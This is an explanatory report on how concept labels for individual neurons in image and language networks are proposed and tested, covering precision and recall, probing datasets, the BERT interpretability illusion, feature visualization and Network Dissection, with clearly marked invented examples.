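# Explaining what a single neuron responds to: how concept labels for neurons are derived and checked

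## What a neuron is and what a label says about it

A neuron label is a short description of the inputs that make one unit of an artificial neural network respond. For example, a unit in a language model might be labelled "legal clauses", and a unit in a network that classifies photographs might be labelled "snow". Labelling neurons is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how trained networks turn inputs into outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good. Nobody designs the network's inner parts by hand, so researchers have to work out what each part does after training.

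Researchers want labels because people can't interpret the raw numbers. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, say that trustworthy descriptions could support work such as assessing safety, detecting bias and editing models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, show a more immediate use. They traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model from Meta, answers the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 neurons that contributed strongly to the answer. With the help of existing labels, they picked out 23 of these neurons and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. When they altered the activations of each group in turn, the model's top answer changed for five of the six groups.

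The other reason is scale. GPT-2 XL, a small language model by present standards, has 307,200 neurons. People cannot inspect that many one at a time, so software now writes most labels, and someone has to check whether they are right.

### The grandmother cell

The idea that one cell might represent one thing is older than the networks discussed in this report. Around 1969 Jerome Lettvin, who taught at MIT, invented a story for his students about a neurosurgeon who discovers several thousand brain cells that respond only to a person's mother. The surgeon removes them from a patient obsessed with his mother, cures him, and moves on to study "grandmother cells". The phrase survived as a joke, and textbooks used it as an absurd contrast to the view that the brain represents an object by a pattern of activity across many cells. Jerzy Konorski, a Polish neurophysiologist, had seriously proposed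 a similar idea a little earlier, under the name "gnostic neuron".

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and colleagues recorded single cells in the brains of epilepsy patients and found some that responded to one celebrity, which made the grandmother cell harder to dismiss as a joke. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) describes a cell that fired for pictures of Halle Berry as Catwoman, for drawings of her and for her written name, but not for other famous actors. The team did not claim that this was the only cell that responded to her, or that no other person would set it off. They read the result as evidence that few cells respond to any one thing, which is a weaker idea than a grandmother cell. Feucht and Bau note that Gabriel Kreiman, who worked on the study, has since come to doubt this line of work.

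The debate continues in neuroscience. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports that for most of the neurons it examined in V1 and V4, two visual areas of the macaque brain, a description in words was enough to generate new images whose predicted responses were at the extremes of the neuron's range. The same question arises for artificial networks, as with the well-known "Spider-Man neuron" in CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. Unlike a brain surgeon, an experimenter studying an artificial network can record every unit on as many inputs as the budget allows and set any activation to any value.

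### How a neuron computes its activation

An artificial neuron is a small calculation. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. With three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ and weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, this is

activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b),

where b is a constant that many networks add and f is the nonlinear function. A common choice for f is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

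Feucht and Bau give an example without the constant. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the weights of the first neuron are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The products are 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606, which sum to 0.666. ReLU leaves that unchanged, so the activation is 0.666. Another neuron in the same layer receives the same inputs but has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92. Its sum is −3.018, so its activation is 0. The weights stay fixed once training ends, so after that only a change in the inputs can change a neuron's activation.

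A convolutional image network applies the same set of weights, called a filter, to each small patch of the image. This produces a map of numbers that are high where the patch matches the filter and low elsewhere. Some researchers call the map a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it, while others call the whole channel a neuron. This report follows the second usage and reduces the map to one number per image, such as its average or its highest value.

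Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part, or MLP, then processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one of the numbers the nonlinear function outputs. Each layer typically has four times as many neurons as there are numbers in the token's list. Each neuron has an activation at every token, and researchers often take the highest to get one number for a sentence.

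Where the numbers are read makes a large difference. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that could account for a model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They needed about a hundredth as many units when they took the numbers before the second matrix rather than after it. They hypothesize that the middle numbers can be meaningful individually because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, whereas the second matrix mixes them together.

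A neuron is active when its activation exceeds a threshold. Feldhus and Kopf count any positive value as active. Feucht and Bau describe work on images in which only the top 1% of a neuron's values count. In many recent models, including Llama, activations can also be strongly negative, and Arora and colleagues use two labels per neuron, one for each sign.

### An invented temperature neuron

A hypothetical neuron in a language model has a very high activation on the sentence "The temperature in Seville reached 41 °C." A researcher who sees only this sentence could reasonably propose any of five labels: the word "temperature"; a stated temperature, such as "20 °C"; hot or cold weather; any number with a unit; or the value in degrees. All five are consistent with the strong response to this sentence, but they lead to different predictions for other sentences.

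| Sentence (invented) | The word "temperature" | A stated temperature | Hot or cold weather | Any number with a unit | The value in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The temperature in Seville reached 41 °C. | active | active | active | active | high |
| Bake the loaf at 230 °C. | inactive | active | inactive | active | very high |
| Store the vaccine at 4 °C. | inactive | active | inactive | active | low |
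| The temperature of the debate rose. | active | inactive | inactive | inactive | no prediction |
| Frost covered the fields at dawn. | inactive | inactive | active | inactive | no prediction |
| The parcel weighs 20 kg. | inactive | inactive | inactive | active | no prediction |

Every stated temperature is also a number with a unit, so temperatures in weather reports and recipes can't show whether a neuron responds only to temperatures or to any number with a unit. The parcel example separates these two labels because it contains a number with a unit that isn't a temperature. Comparing the loaf and vaccine examples, which give different temperatures, then shows whether the neuron responds equally to any stated temperature or its activation depends on how hot it is.

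Real neurons raise the same difficulty. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages (54 questions) and estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer. One neuron in layer 14 contributed more to every question about hot and cold than to any question about size or speed. Its automatically written label was the temperature unit "°C", although a question such as "What is the opposite of hot?" contains no unit. The label may well describe the texts on which that neuron is most active, but it is too narrow to describe what the neuron did in this task. Other neurons that stood out on the same questions had labels such as "temperature ranges and conditions" or mentions of heat and warming. These labels are similar in wording but lead to quite different predictions about what a neuron responds to.

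### Four claims in one label

A person who labels the invented neuron "stated temperatures" could mean up to four things: that it responds to stated temperatures, that it responds to nothing else, that its activation rises or falls with the temperature stated, and that the network uses it to process temperatures. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

To test whether the neuron responds to the concept, a researcher collects inputs that fit the label and measures the share that activate the neuron, which is called the label's precision. These inputs should include unusual instances, here perhaps "68 °F", "293 kelvin" and "twenty degrees below zero". To test whether the neuron responds only to the concept, the researcher collects inputs that activate the neuron and measures the share that fit the label, which is called the recall. These names treat the label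 as the prediction and the neuron's behaviour as the truth, so they are the reverse of what readers who think of the neuron as a detector may expect.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a toy example to show why both precision and recall are necessary. An imaginary neuron that is active on pets is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" is too broad, but still has a recall of 1 because everything that activates the neuron is an animal. Its precision is only 0.5. The label "dog" is too narrow, but still has a precision of 1, with a recall of 0.67. Only "pet" scores 1 on both.

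Huang and colleagues combine the two claims into the statement that a neuron activates on "all and only" the inputs that fit its label. A neuron that does this is a concept detector, and showing that a neuron is one takes a good deal of evidence. In one of their real examples, a neuron in GPT-2 XL was labeled "days of the week". It was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another, so it did not activate on all the inputs that fit the label. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, so it did not activate only on those inputs.

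The third claim, tracking, is that a neuron's activation varies with an amount. The invented neuron would track temperature if its activations at 10 °C, 20 °C and 30 °C were 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. If its activation were 2.0 at all three, it would respond to temperatures without tracking them. The test for tracking is to change the number and keep the rest of the sentence the same. It needs a wide range of values, because a neuron can also activate most strongly at a value in the middle. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, looked for neurons sensitive to the size of numbers in 17 language models. When they ranked neurons by how well a straight line fitted their activations, they found only neurons that rise or fall steadily and missed those that peak in the middle. A method that also allowed for curves found neurons with a middle peak in every model.

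Wu and colleagues also compared responses to "17" and "seventeen" to check whether such neurons respond to the number or only to its digits. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the peaked neurons' response curves for the two spellings had correlations of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for randomly chosen neurons. This is some evidence that the peaked neurons respond to the quantity itself, though the margin over randomly chosen neurons was modest in one of the models. An equivalent test for the temperature neuron would compare "20 °C" with "twenty degrees Celsius", and a harder one would compare it with "68 °F".

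Recording activations cannot establish the fourth claim, that the network uses the neuron in the way the label suggests, because a neuron can follow temperature perfectly even if later layers don't use it. Testing this claim requires intervening in the network. Huang and colleagues do this with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They run the model on one year but give the neuron the activation it had on a different year, then check whether the answer changes to match. For the invented neuron, one could run the prompt "It is 35 °C outside, so put on a" with the neuron's activation from the same prompt at −5 °C, and see whether the model now suggests a coat. Such experiments can contradict what the recordings suggest. When Wu and colleagues raised the activations of the single neurons most selective for a concept, the text got worse and the concept did not appear, but it did appear when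 they pushed the activations along a direction shared by many neurons.

Published scores test some of these claims better than others. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives each label four scores. Clarity measures whether texts written to fit the label produce higher activations than random texts, which is relevant to the first claim. Responsiveness compares activations on natural texts with and without the concept. Purity measures whether high activations occur only with the concept, which is the second claim. Faithfulness measures whether changing the activation makes the model write more about the concept, which is relevant to the fourth claim. None of the scores tests tracking, because the method assumes that a concept is either present in a text or absent. Separate scores are still useful. In one example, a unit that responded to the expression "under someone's belt" was labeled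 "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, but the label was too vague to produce new texts that activated the unit.

### Neurons with several meanings, and features

The second claim is far from true for many neurons. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, so no single short phrase covers them. Feldhus and Kopf attribute this to networks representing more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons. In an experiment on image networks, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) used a vision-language model to sort neurons into polysemantic ones and monosemantic ones, which respond to a single visual feature.

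Many researchers have therefore turned to other units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of directions. It has many more directions than the layer has neurons, but uses only a few for any given input. Each direction is called a sparse autoencoder feature. Like a neuron, a feature yields one number per input, so researchers can label it and test the label in much the same way. Several studies in this report cover both neurons and features.

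### What goes in and what comes out

The label "stated temperatures" describes the inputs that activate a neuron. A label can also describe the neuron's effect on the output, such as "makes words for warm clothing more likely". Oikarinen and colleagues distinguish the two by splitting the network at the neuron. An input label approximates the first part, from the input to the activation, and an output label approximates the second, from the activation to the network's output. Most published labels are input labels.

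What activates a feature can differ a great deal from how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about business and financial competition. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war. Both descriptions are correct, and together they suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

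To see how general this is, the same researchers compared labels written from the inputs that activate a unit (input labels) with labels written from the words the unit promotes (output labels). One test asked whether new sentences written to fit the label activated the unit more than neutral sentences did. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, input labels passed in 85.6% of cases and output labels in 71.2%. The other test amplified a unit and asked a language model to pick the resulting text out of three sets, using only the label. For one group of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2 2B, a Google model, output labels did better on this test, with 56.5% against 49.2% for input labels, where guessing would give 33%. Combining both kinds of information generally gave the best results, which is a good reason not to expect one phrase to describe both what activates a unit and how the unit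 affects the output.

Arithmetic is a more extreme case. Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 10,000 addition problems and found neurons that contributed to the answer almost only when the sum ended in a particular digit. The automatic labels for these neurons mostly mentioned numbers or dates in general. One neuron contributed when the sum ended in 7, but its label described the format of years in texts on US presidents and historical timelines, with two example years that both ended in 7.

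## Recording what makes the neuron respond

An input label summarises a record of a neuron's activations, so anything missing from the record will be missing from the label. Researchers make the record in four steps, and their choices at each step can change the label. They select a set of inputs, run it through the network and store the activations, decide which activations count as active, and pick a few examples for a person or a language model to describe.

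### From a dataset to a set of activations

The set of inputs is called the probing dataset. Ideally it would contain everything the neuron can respond to, but nobody knows in advance what that is. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of web text through Google's Gemma 2 9B in pieces of 256 tokens and recorded the activity of about 131,000 sparse autoencoder features per layer. On average, 15% of a layer's features were never active and another 15% were active no more than 200 times. Many of these features did respond to different text. On the Pile, a collection closer to the autoencoders' training data, only 1% were never active. Using longer pieces of 1,024 tokens also reduced the share that was never active, from 15% to 5%.

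A neuron can have many activations on one input, and how a researcher reduces them to a single number affects which inputs rank highest. For images, the usual practice is to average over all positions, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026). Averaging favours images in which the pattern fills the frame, whereas taking the maximum also picks out images with one small, strong patch. Researchers can also cover the inactive parts of an image or overlay a heatmap, so that whoever writes the label can see which parts activated the neuron.

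The threshold is easy to set for sparse autoencoder features, because nearly all of them are exactly zero at any token. In the autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 features were active at once. Ordinary neurons can have many small activations close to zero, so the researcher has to choose a threshold.

A cut-off such as "the top 1% of values" limits how well any label can score, because it makes every neuron active on 1% of image regions, however common its concept is. If snow covers 5% of the regions in the dataset, even a perfect snow neuron can be active on only a fifth of them, so the label "snow" can't have a precision above 0.2. If snow covers 0.1% of the regions, at most a tenth of the active regions can contain snow, so the label's recall can't exceed 0.1.

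### Which examples to draw

Most researchers started with top examples, which are the easiest to describe, but these leave out everything that activates the neuron less strongly. To measure how much this omission harms labels, Paulo and colleagues had a language model label more than 500 features from top examples only, from active examples drawn at random, or from equal samples of each tenth of the ranked activations. They tested every label on 100 active passages, ten from each tenth, and 100 inactive ones.

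Labels from top examples were short and specific. They ruled out inactive passages best, but they missed many weaker activations and had the lowest average accuracy. The other two sampling methods scored about the same as each other. Their labels covered more of the weaker activations, though sampling from every tenth sometimes produced a label too broad to be useful.

*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) compared two ways of choosing points to cover "every range" of activations in an image network. Spacing the points so that equal shares of the data fell between them put too many near zero, where most activations are. Spacing them evenly between the lowest and highest values gave the most informative pictures, although the researchers judged this by eye. Linear explanations, covered in the next section, use the whole range instead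 of a handful of examples.

Puri and colleagues sample from the 1,000 passages with the highest activations instead of taking the top few, because those few may be atypical.

Random inputs, by contrast, reveal almost nothing about what activates a sparse autoencoder feature. Paulo and colleagues estimate that such a feature is active in fewer than 0.01% of contexts, so 1,000 random passages would contain, on average, less than 0.1 active passages. Random passages are still useful as inactive examples, but they are usually easy to distinguish from what the label describes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder inactive examples, in which a similar feature is active.

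The random choice of active examples also has a surprisingly large effect on the scores of individual features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored labels for sparse autoencoder features in two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. One score measured how well another model could use a label to pick out active passages. They calculated the share of variation in this score that came from stable differences between features. This share was 0.82 for the smaller model and 0.93 for the larger one when they only reworded the labels, but it fell to 0.18 and 0.07 when they redrew the active examples at random from the same corpus. The average score over all features hardly changed, so reporting only averages would hide the problem.

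### The interpretability illusion in BERT

Drawing more examples from one corpus can't show how a neuron responds to kinds of text the corpus lacks. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading relying on one corpus can be. BERT, an early language model from Google, turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers treated each number in the final layer as a neuron and recorded its value on 624,712 sentences from questions on the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

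Neuron 221's top examples followed a different pattern in each of three datasets. In the Quora set, they were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they were sentences about events that began with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006". In the novels, they described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who had seen only one of these lists would have had a clear label and little reason to doubt it.

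To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets were the top examples of 25 randomly chosen neurons, and 29 were random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets but in only 14% of the random ones, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But the patterns rarely held from one corpus to the next. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

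The researchers also made 33 sets by ranking sentences along random directions, each an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers. Both judges found a pattern in 82% of these sets. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron itself stands for anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to BERT giving similar sentences similar lists of numbers, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. The four sources also occupy separate regions, so the cluster of sentences at the far end of a direction differs from source to source. Unusual sentences added to the illusion. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top examples of 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions supplied 48% of all top examples. The illusion remained when the researchers removed that 1%, and even when they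 removed the most unusual 10%.

Some meanings held in all four sources. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened within a single source for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, and in all four sources for 1.9%, which is far more than chance would produce. A label that holds in only one source can still be true if it names the source. For example, "Questions about song meanings, among Quora questions" could be a fair description of neuron 221's top examples.

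Bolukbasi and colleagues examined neurons in the model's final output but not those in the middle layer of an MLP, which may be easier to interpret individually. But the choice of dataset matters in image networks too. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) labelled neurons with Network Dissection, a method that picks the best match from a list of concepts, using two collections of annotated photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. Of 123 neurons that responded strongly, 69 got very different labels from the two collections. Neurons with several meanings could explain only a few of these cases, since just 7 of the 69 responded strongly to both concepts.

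Changing the corpus also affects sparse autoencoder features. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the Pile with C4, both general collections of web text. On one of their scores, the ten best features on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than chance would predict. Feature specialisation is a poor explanation for this difference because the two collections contain similar text, though it might explain a difference between Wikipedia and computer code.

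### Making an image instead of finding one

Feature visualization creates an input that strongly activates the neuron, instead of using the probing dataset. It works best for images because pixels, unlike words, can be adjusted by tiny amounts. Feucht and Bau trace the idea to Dumitru Erhan, who proposed it in 2009. If a(x) is the neuron's activation on image x, the aim is to find the x that maximizes a(x) while limiting the overall size of the pixel values.

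The method starts from random noise. At each step, the computer works out how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it:

new x = x + η × (gradient of a at x),

where η is a small step size. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

On its own, this usually produces a noisy pattern of fine detail that activates the neuron strongly but looks like nothing in a photograph. Researchers therefore add regularisers, which push the result towards more natural images. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an influential guide by Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, describes three kinds:

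- Frequency penalties discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They also remove real edges.
- Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or resizing the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain.
- Learned priors use a second network, trained on real images, to keep the result realistic. It can then be hard to tell which details come from the neuron and which from the second network.

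The guide argues that this method can separate what causes a neuron to activate from what appears alongside the cause in photographs. But a single generated image may show only one of the things that activate the neuron. For one neuron, the image seemed to show the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responded mostly to fur. Photographs supported this, including one of a spoon similar to the fur in colour and texture. The same technique showed that another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars.

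### Whether the images can be trusted

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything. The researchers added a small circuit to Inception V1, a 2014 image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. The circuit detected whether an image was a photograph or synthetic, and passed on the activation of a feather unit for photographs and a donut unit for synthetic images. Its output unit therefore responded to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization showed a donut. When the researchers used such circuits to scramble the visualizations for the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a second method, they made the visualizations of all 512 neurons in a layer of another network nearly identical, with no loss of accuracy.

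This matters to an outside auditor, but most researchers have no reason to suspect sabotage, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception V1. If a feature visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same neurons as photographs of cats. They measured how similar the activations were in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

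They also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest points gives very little information about the rest of it. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and a researcher knows exactly which images produce those two values. For any other image, the safest guess is 0.5, which could be wrong by up to 0.5. Without further knowledge of the network, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, or even a correct answer about whether the activation is closer to 0 or to 1.

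The proof concerns the worst case, and feature visualizations may be far more reliable for real neurons. It also gives little reason to prefer top examples to visualizations, since both come from the high end of the neuron's activation range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to come up with ideas about a neuron but not to confirm them, and always looking at real images as well.

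### What people can predict from the examples

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how much such images help people predict a neuron's response. They showed participants images that activated a neuron in Inception V1 very strongly or very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% of the time after seeing photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts did no better than other participants.

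Photographs might have had an advantage in that task because the answers were photographs too. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) used a task that should have favoured synthetic images. Participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with a different patch covered, and chose the one that would activate the neuron more. They scored 68% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of example, and 60% with no examples. Synthetic images helped a little, but had no clear advantage over the other examples in showing what caused the neuron to respond.

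Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that neither larger networks nor more training data made units easier to interpret, even though larger networks have more neurons to divide concepts among. They tested 767 units from nine networks, using the same task as Borowski and colleagues, and collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 people. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about 1 million. Participants scored about 80% with photographs on all nine networks, and slightly lower on the newest designs than on Inception V1. The largest of these networks is small by present standards, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

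Even the 80% score overstates how well participants understood the neuron, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of its range. The researchers repeated the test on two networks with less extreme photographs. Scores dropped sharply once the photographs came from around the 99th percentile of activations, and fell almost to chance with synthetic examples. Participants had learned what activates a neuron most, but much less about how it responds to other images.

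One of the two lines of work that followed replaces the participants with an automated score. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) develops such a score, which correlates well with people's results. The project's website, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, shows that the score also reproduces the ranking of the networks.

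The other line of work tries to improve the images. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, extended feature visualization to the intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, created images whose activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those of real images, instead of making the activation as high as possible. They tested the method first on the output units of ResNet-50, an image classifier, where the right answer is known. A separate model recognised the intended class in 67% of their images, compared with 13% for a leading earlier method and 69% for real photographs. In a study, 58 participants also rated the new method's images of inner neurons as closer to the photographs that activated those neurons.

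These synthetic images are much easier to recognise, but for an inner neuron the method takes its real images from the neuron's top examples in the probing dataset. If that dataset is too narrow, the synthetic images will also be too narrow.

### The temperature neuron in two corpora

Suppose a researcher records the invented temperature neuron's activation on a collection of recipes and a collection of weather reports, and counts the neuron as active when its activation is above 1.0. The table gives the top three examples from each collection and one weaker example.

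| Corpus (invented) | Sentence (invented) | Activation (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes, top | Roast the peppers at 240 °C. | 6.3 |
| Recipes, top | Bake the loaf at 230 °C. | 6.2 |
| Recipes, top | Preheat the oven to 220 °C. | 6.1 |
| Recipes, weaker | Chill the dough at 5 °C. | 2.1 |
| Weather, top | The temperature in Seville reached 41 °C. | 5.0 |
| Weather, top | Highs of 39 °C are likely on Friday. | 4.9 |
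| Weather, top | Córdoba recorded 38 °C by noon. | 4.8 |
| Weather, weaker | Expect 6 °C overnight along the coast. | 2.2 |

The top recipes suggest the label "oven temperatures", and the top weather reports suggest "hot weather". Combining the two collections doesn't help if the researcher still keeps only the top three examples, because all three come from recipes. The weaker examples are more useful because they include sentences about chilled dough and a cold night on the coast, which activate the neuron but fit neither label. "Stated temperatures" fits all eight sentences, but so does "any number with a unit". The activations also rise with the temperature, but eight sentences with different wording are too few to show that temperature causes the increase.

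### Practical choices

A probing dataset should cover several kinds of text or image, and the researcher should look at the top examples from each kind separately before combining them. For the temperature neuron, medical notes, physics textbooks and product manuals would add body temperatures, temperatures in kelvin and many numbers with other units. Passage length also matters. Paulo and colleagues showed their labelling model 32 tokens at a time and expected to miss features that depend on longer stretches of text.

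A label should be checked on different examples from those used to propose it, since it can fit incidental features of the original examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate sets of articles for proposing and checking labels, with about 500,000 tokens in each. Splitting by article is safer than splitting by sentence, because sentences from the same article often share names and subjects. Checking on a different kind of source is stricter still, and the BERT results suggest that many labels would fail that check.

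*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* keeps up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the ranked non-zero activations, or 30 in all. Paulo and colleagues use 40, and found that adding more improved the labels only slightly. People also benefit from seeing more than one example. In experiments by Borowski and colleagues, participants guided by a single photograph scored only 73%.

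Drawing several sets of examples is probably a better use of effort than drawing one larger set. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend doing this and checking whether the same features score well each time. They also ask researchers to report the corpus and its size, the method for selecting examples, the number of draws, and the model that wrote the labels.

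## Choosing the label from a list of concepts

The most direct way to label a neuron from its recorded activations is to measure how well each concept on a fixed list matches them and choose the best match. Researchers developed the main versions of this approach for image networks between 2017 and 2024. Many labels now come from language models instead, but a fixed list lets researchers test every concept in the same way, and anyone with the same list and images can repeat the test. However, this method can never choose a concept that isn't on the list.

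### Network Dissection

The oldest of these methods comes from Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They merged several collections of annotated photographs into one called Broden, which covers about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the annotations mark individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. A black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "black", "leg" and "cat". The method has five steps:

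1. Run every image through the network and record the neuron's activation map.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of all the values in these maps exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold as active.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are active and show the concept, and divide by the number that are active or show the concept. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
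5. Keep the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

Suppose an invented dataset has 10,000 pixels and a neuron is active on 50 of them.

| Concept (invented) | Pixels that show it | Of these, active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 80 | 30 | 30 / (50 + 80 − 30) = 0.30 |
| Skis | 20 | 15 | 15 / (50 + 20 − 15) = 0.27 |
| White | 1,000 | 45 | 45 / (50 + 1,000 − 45) = 0.045 |

The neuron's label is "snow", the concept with the highest IoU. "White" covers 45 of the 50 pixels where the neuron is active, a recall of 0.9, but the neuron is inactive on 955 of the 1,000 white pixels, so the IoU is only about 0.04. If "snow" were not on the list, the label would be "skis", which has an IoU almost as high as that of "snow".

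The 0.04 cut-off is low, and even "white" passes it. If a concept covers as many pixels as the neuron is active on, an IoU of 0.04 means they overlap on less than 8% of those pixels. Bau and colleagues used the cut-off to compare networks, and found that other values changed the number of labelled neurons but not the ranking of the networks. They call every neuron that passes the cut-off a "detector", which is a much weaker requirement than responding to all instances of a concept and only to those.

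Human raters also judged whether the labels described the regions of 15 images that most activated each neuron. The test covered only neurons that people could interpret consistently in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the method's labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The method's labels did worse there because Broden had too few colours and textures to describe most of those neurons well.

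Another experiment tested whether single neurons are the right thing to label. The researchers replaced the 256 neurons of an AlexNet layer with 256 random mixtures of them, which carry the same information. Network Dissection then found 80% fewer distinct concepts. This result is compatible with the patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues' judges saw in random directions in BERT, because the networks differ and a person can describe any pattern, whereas Network Dissection requires an overlap with a listed concept.

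The method's main drawback is that people have to annotate pixels by hand. It also discards all but the top 0.5% of activations, and it can't label a neuron with a combination of concepts.

### Formulas with AND, OR and NOT

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) removed the last of these limits by allowing labels such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their list had 1,105 concepts. Joining three of them in a chain with AND, OR or AND NOT gives about 12 billion formulas, too many to check one by one, so they used beam search. This method scores each concept on its own by IoU and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of the ten with every concept on the list, keeps the ten best-scoring new formulas, and repeats this step until the formulas reach the maximum length.

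For 512 neurons in an image network, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Part of this gain is automatic, since a search that allows longer formulas can always keep a short one if it finds nothing better. But some of the formulas were clearly more informative than single concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula had an IoU of 0.17 and included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, so the neuron responded to sports grounds in general.

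Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Their list of concepts contained 2,000 common words, parts of speech and measures of how many words the two sentences share. One neuron's formula mostly described cases where the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not. The better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the model was when that neuron was active, while the opposite was true in the image network. Mu and Andreas suggest that a language neuron that can be described in a few words is probably relying on a shortcut.

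Beam search can miss the best formula by discarding its beginning at an early step. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that always finds the best formula of up to three concepts. On Broden, beam search had returned a different formula for 9% of neurons in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The differences in score were small. Among the ResNet neurons with different formulas, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

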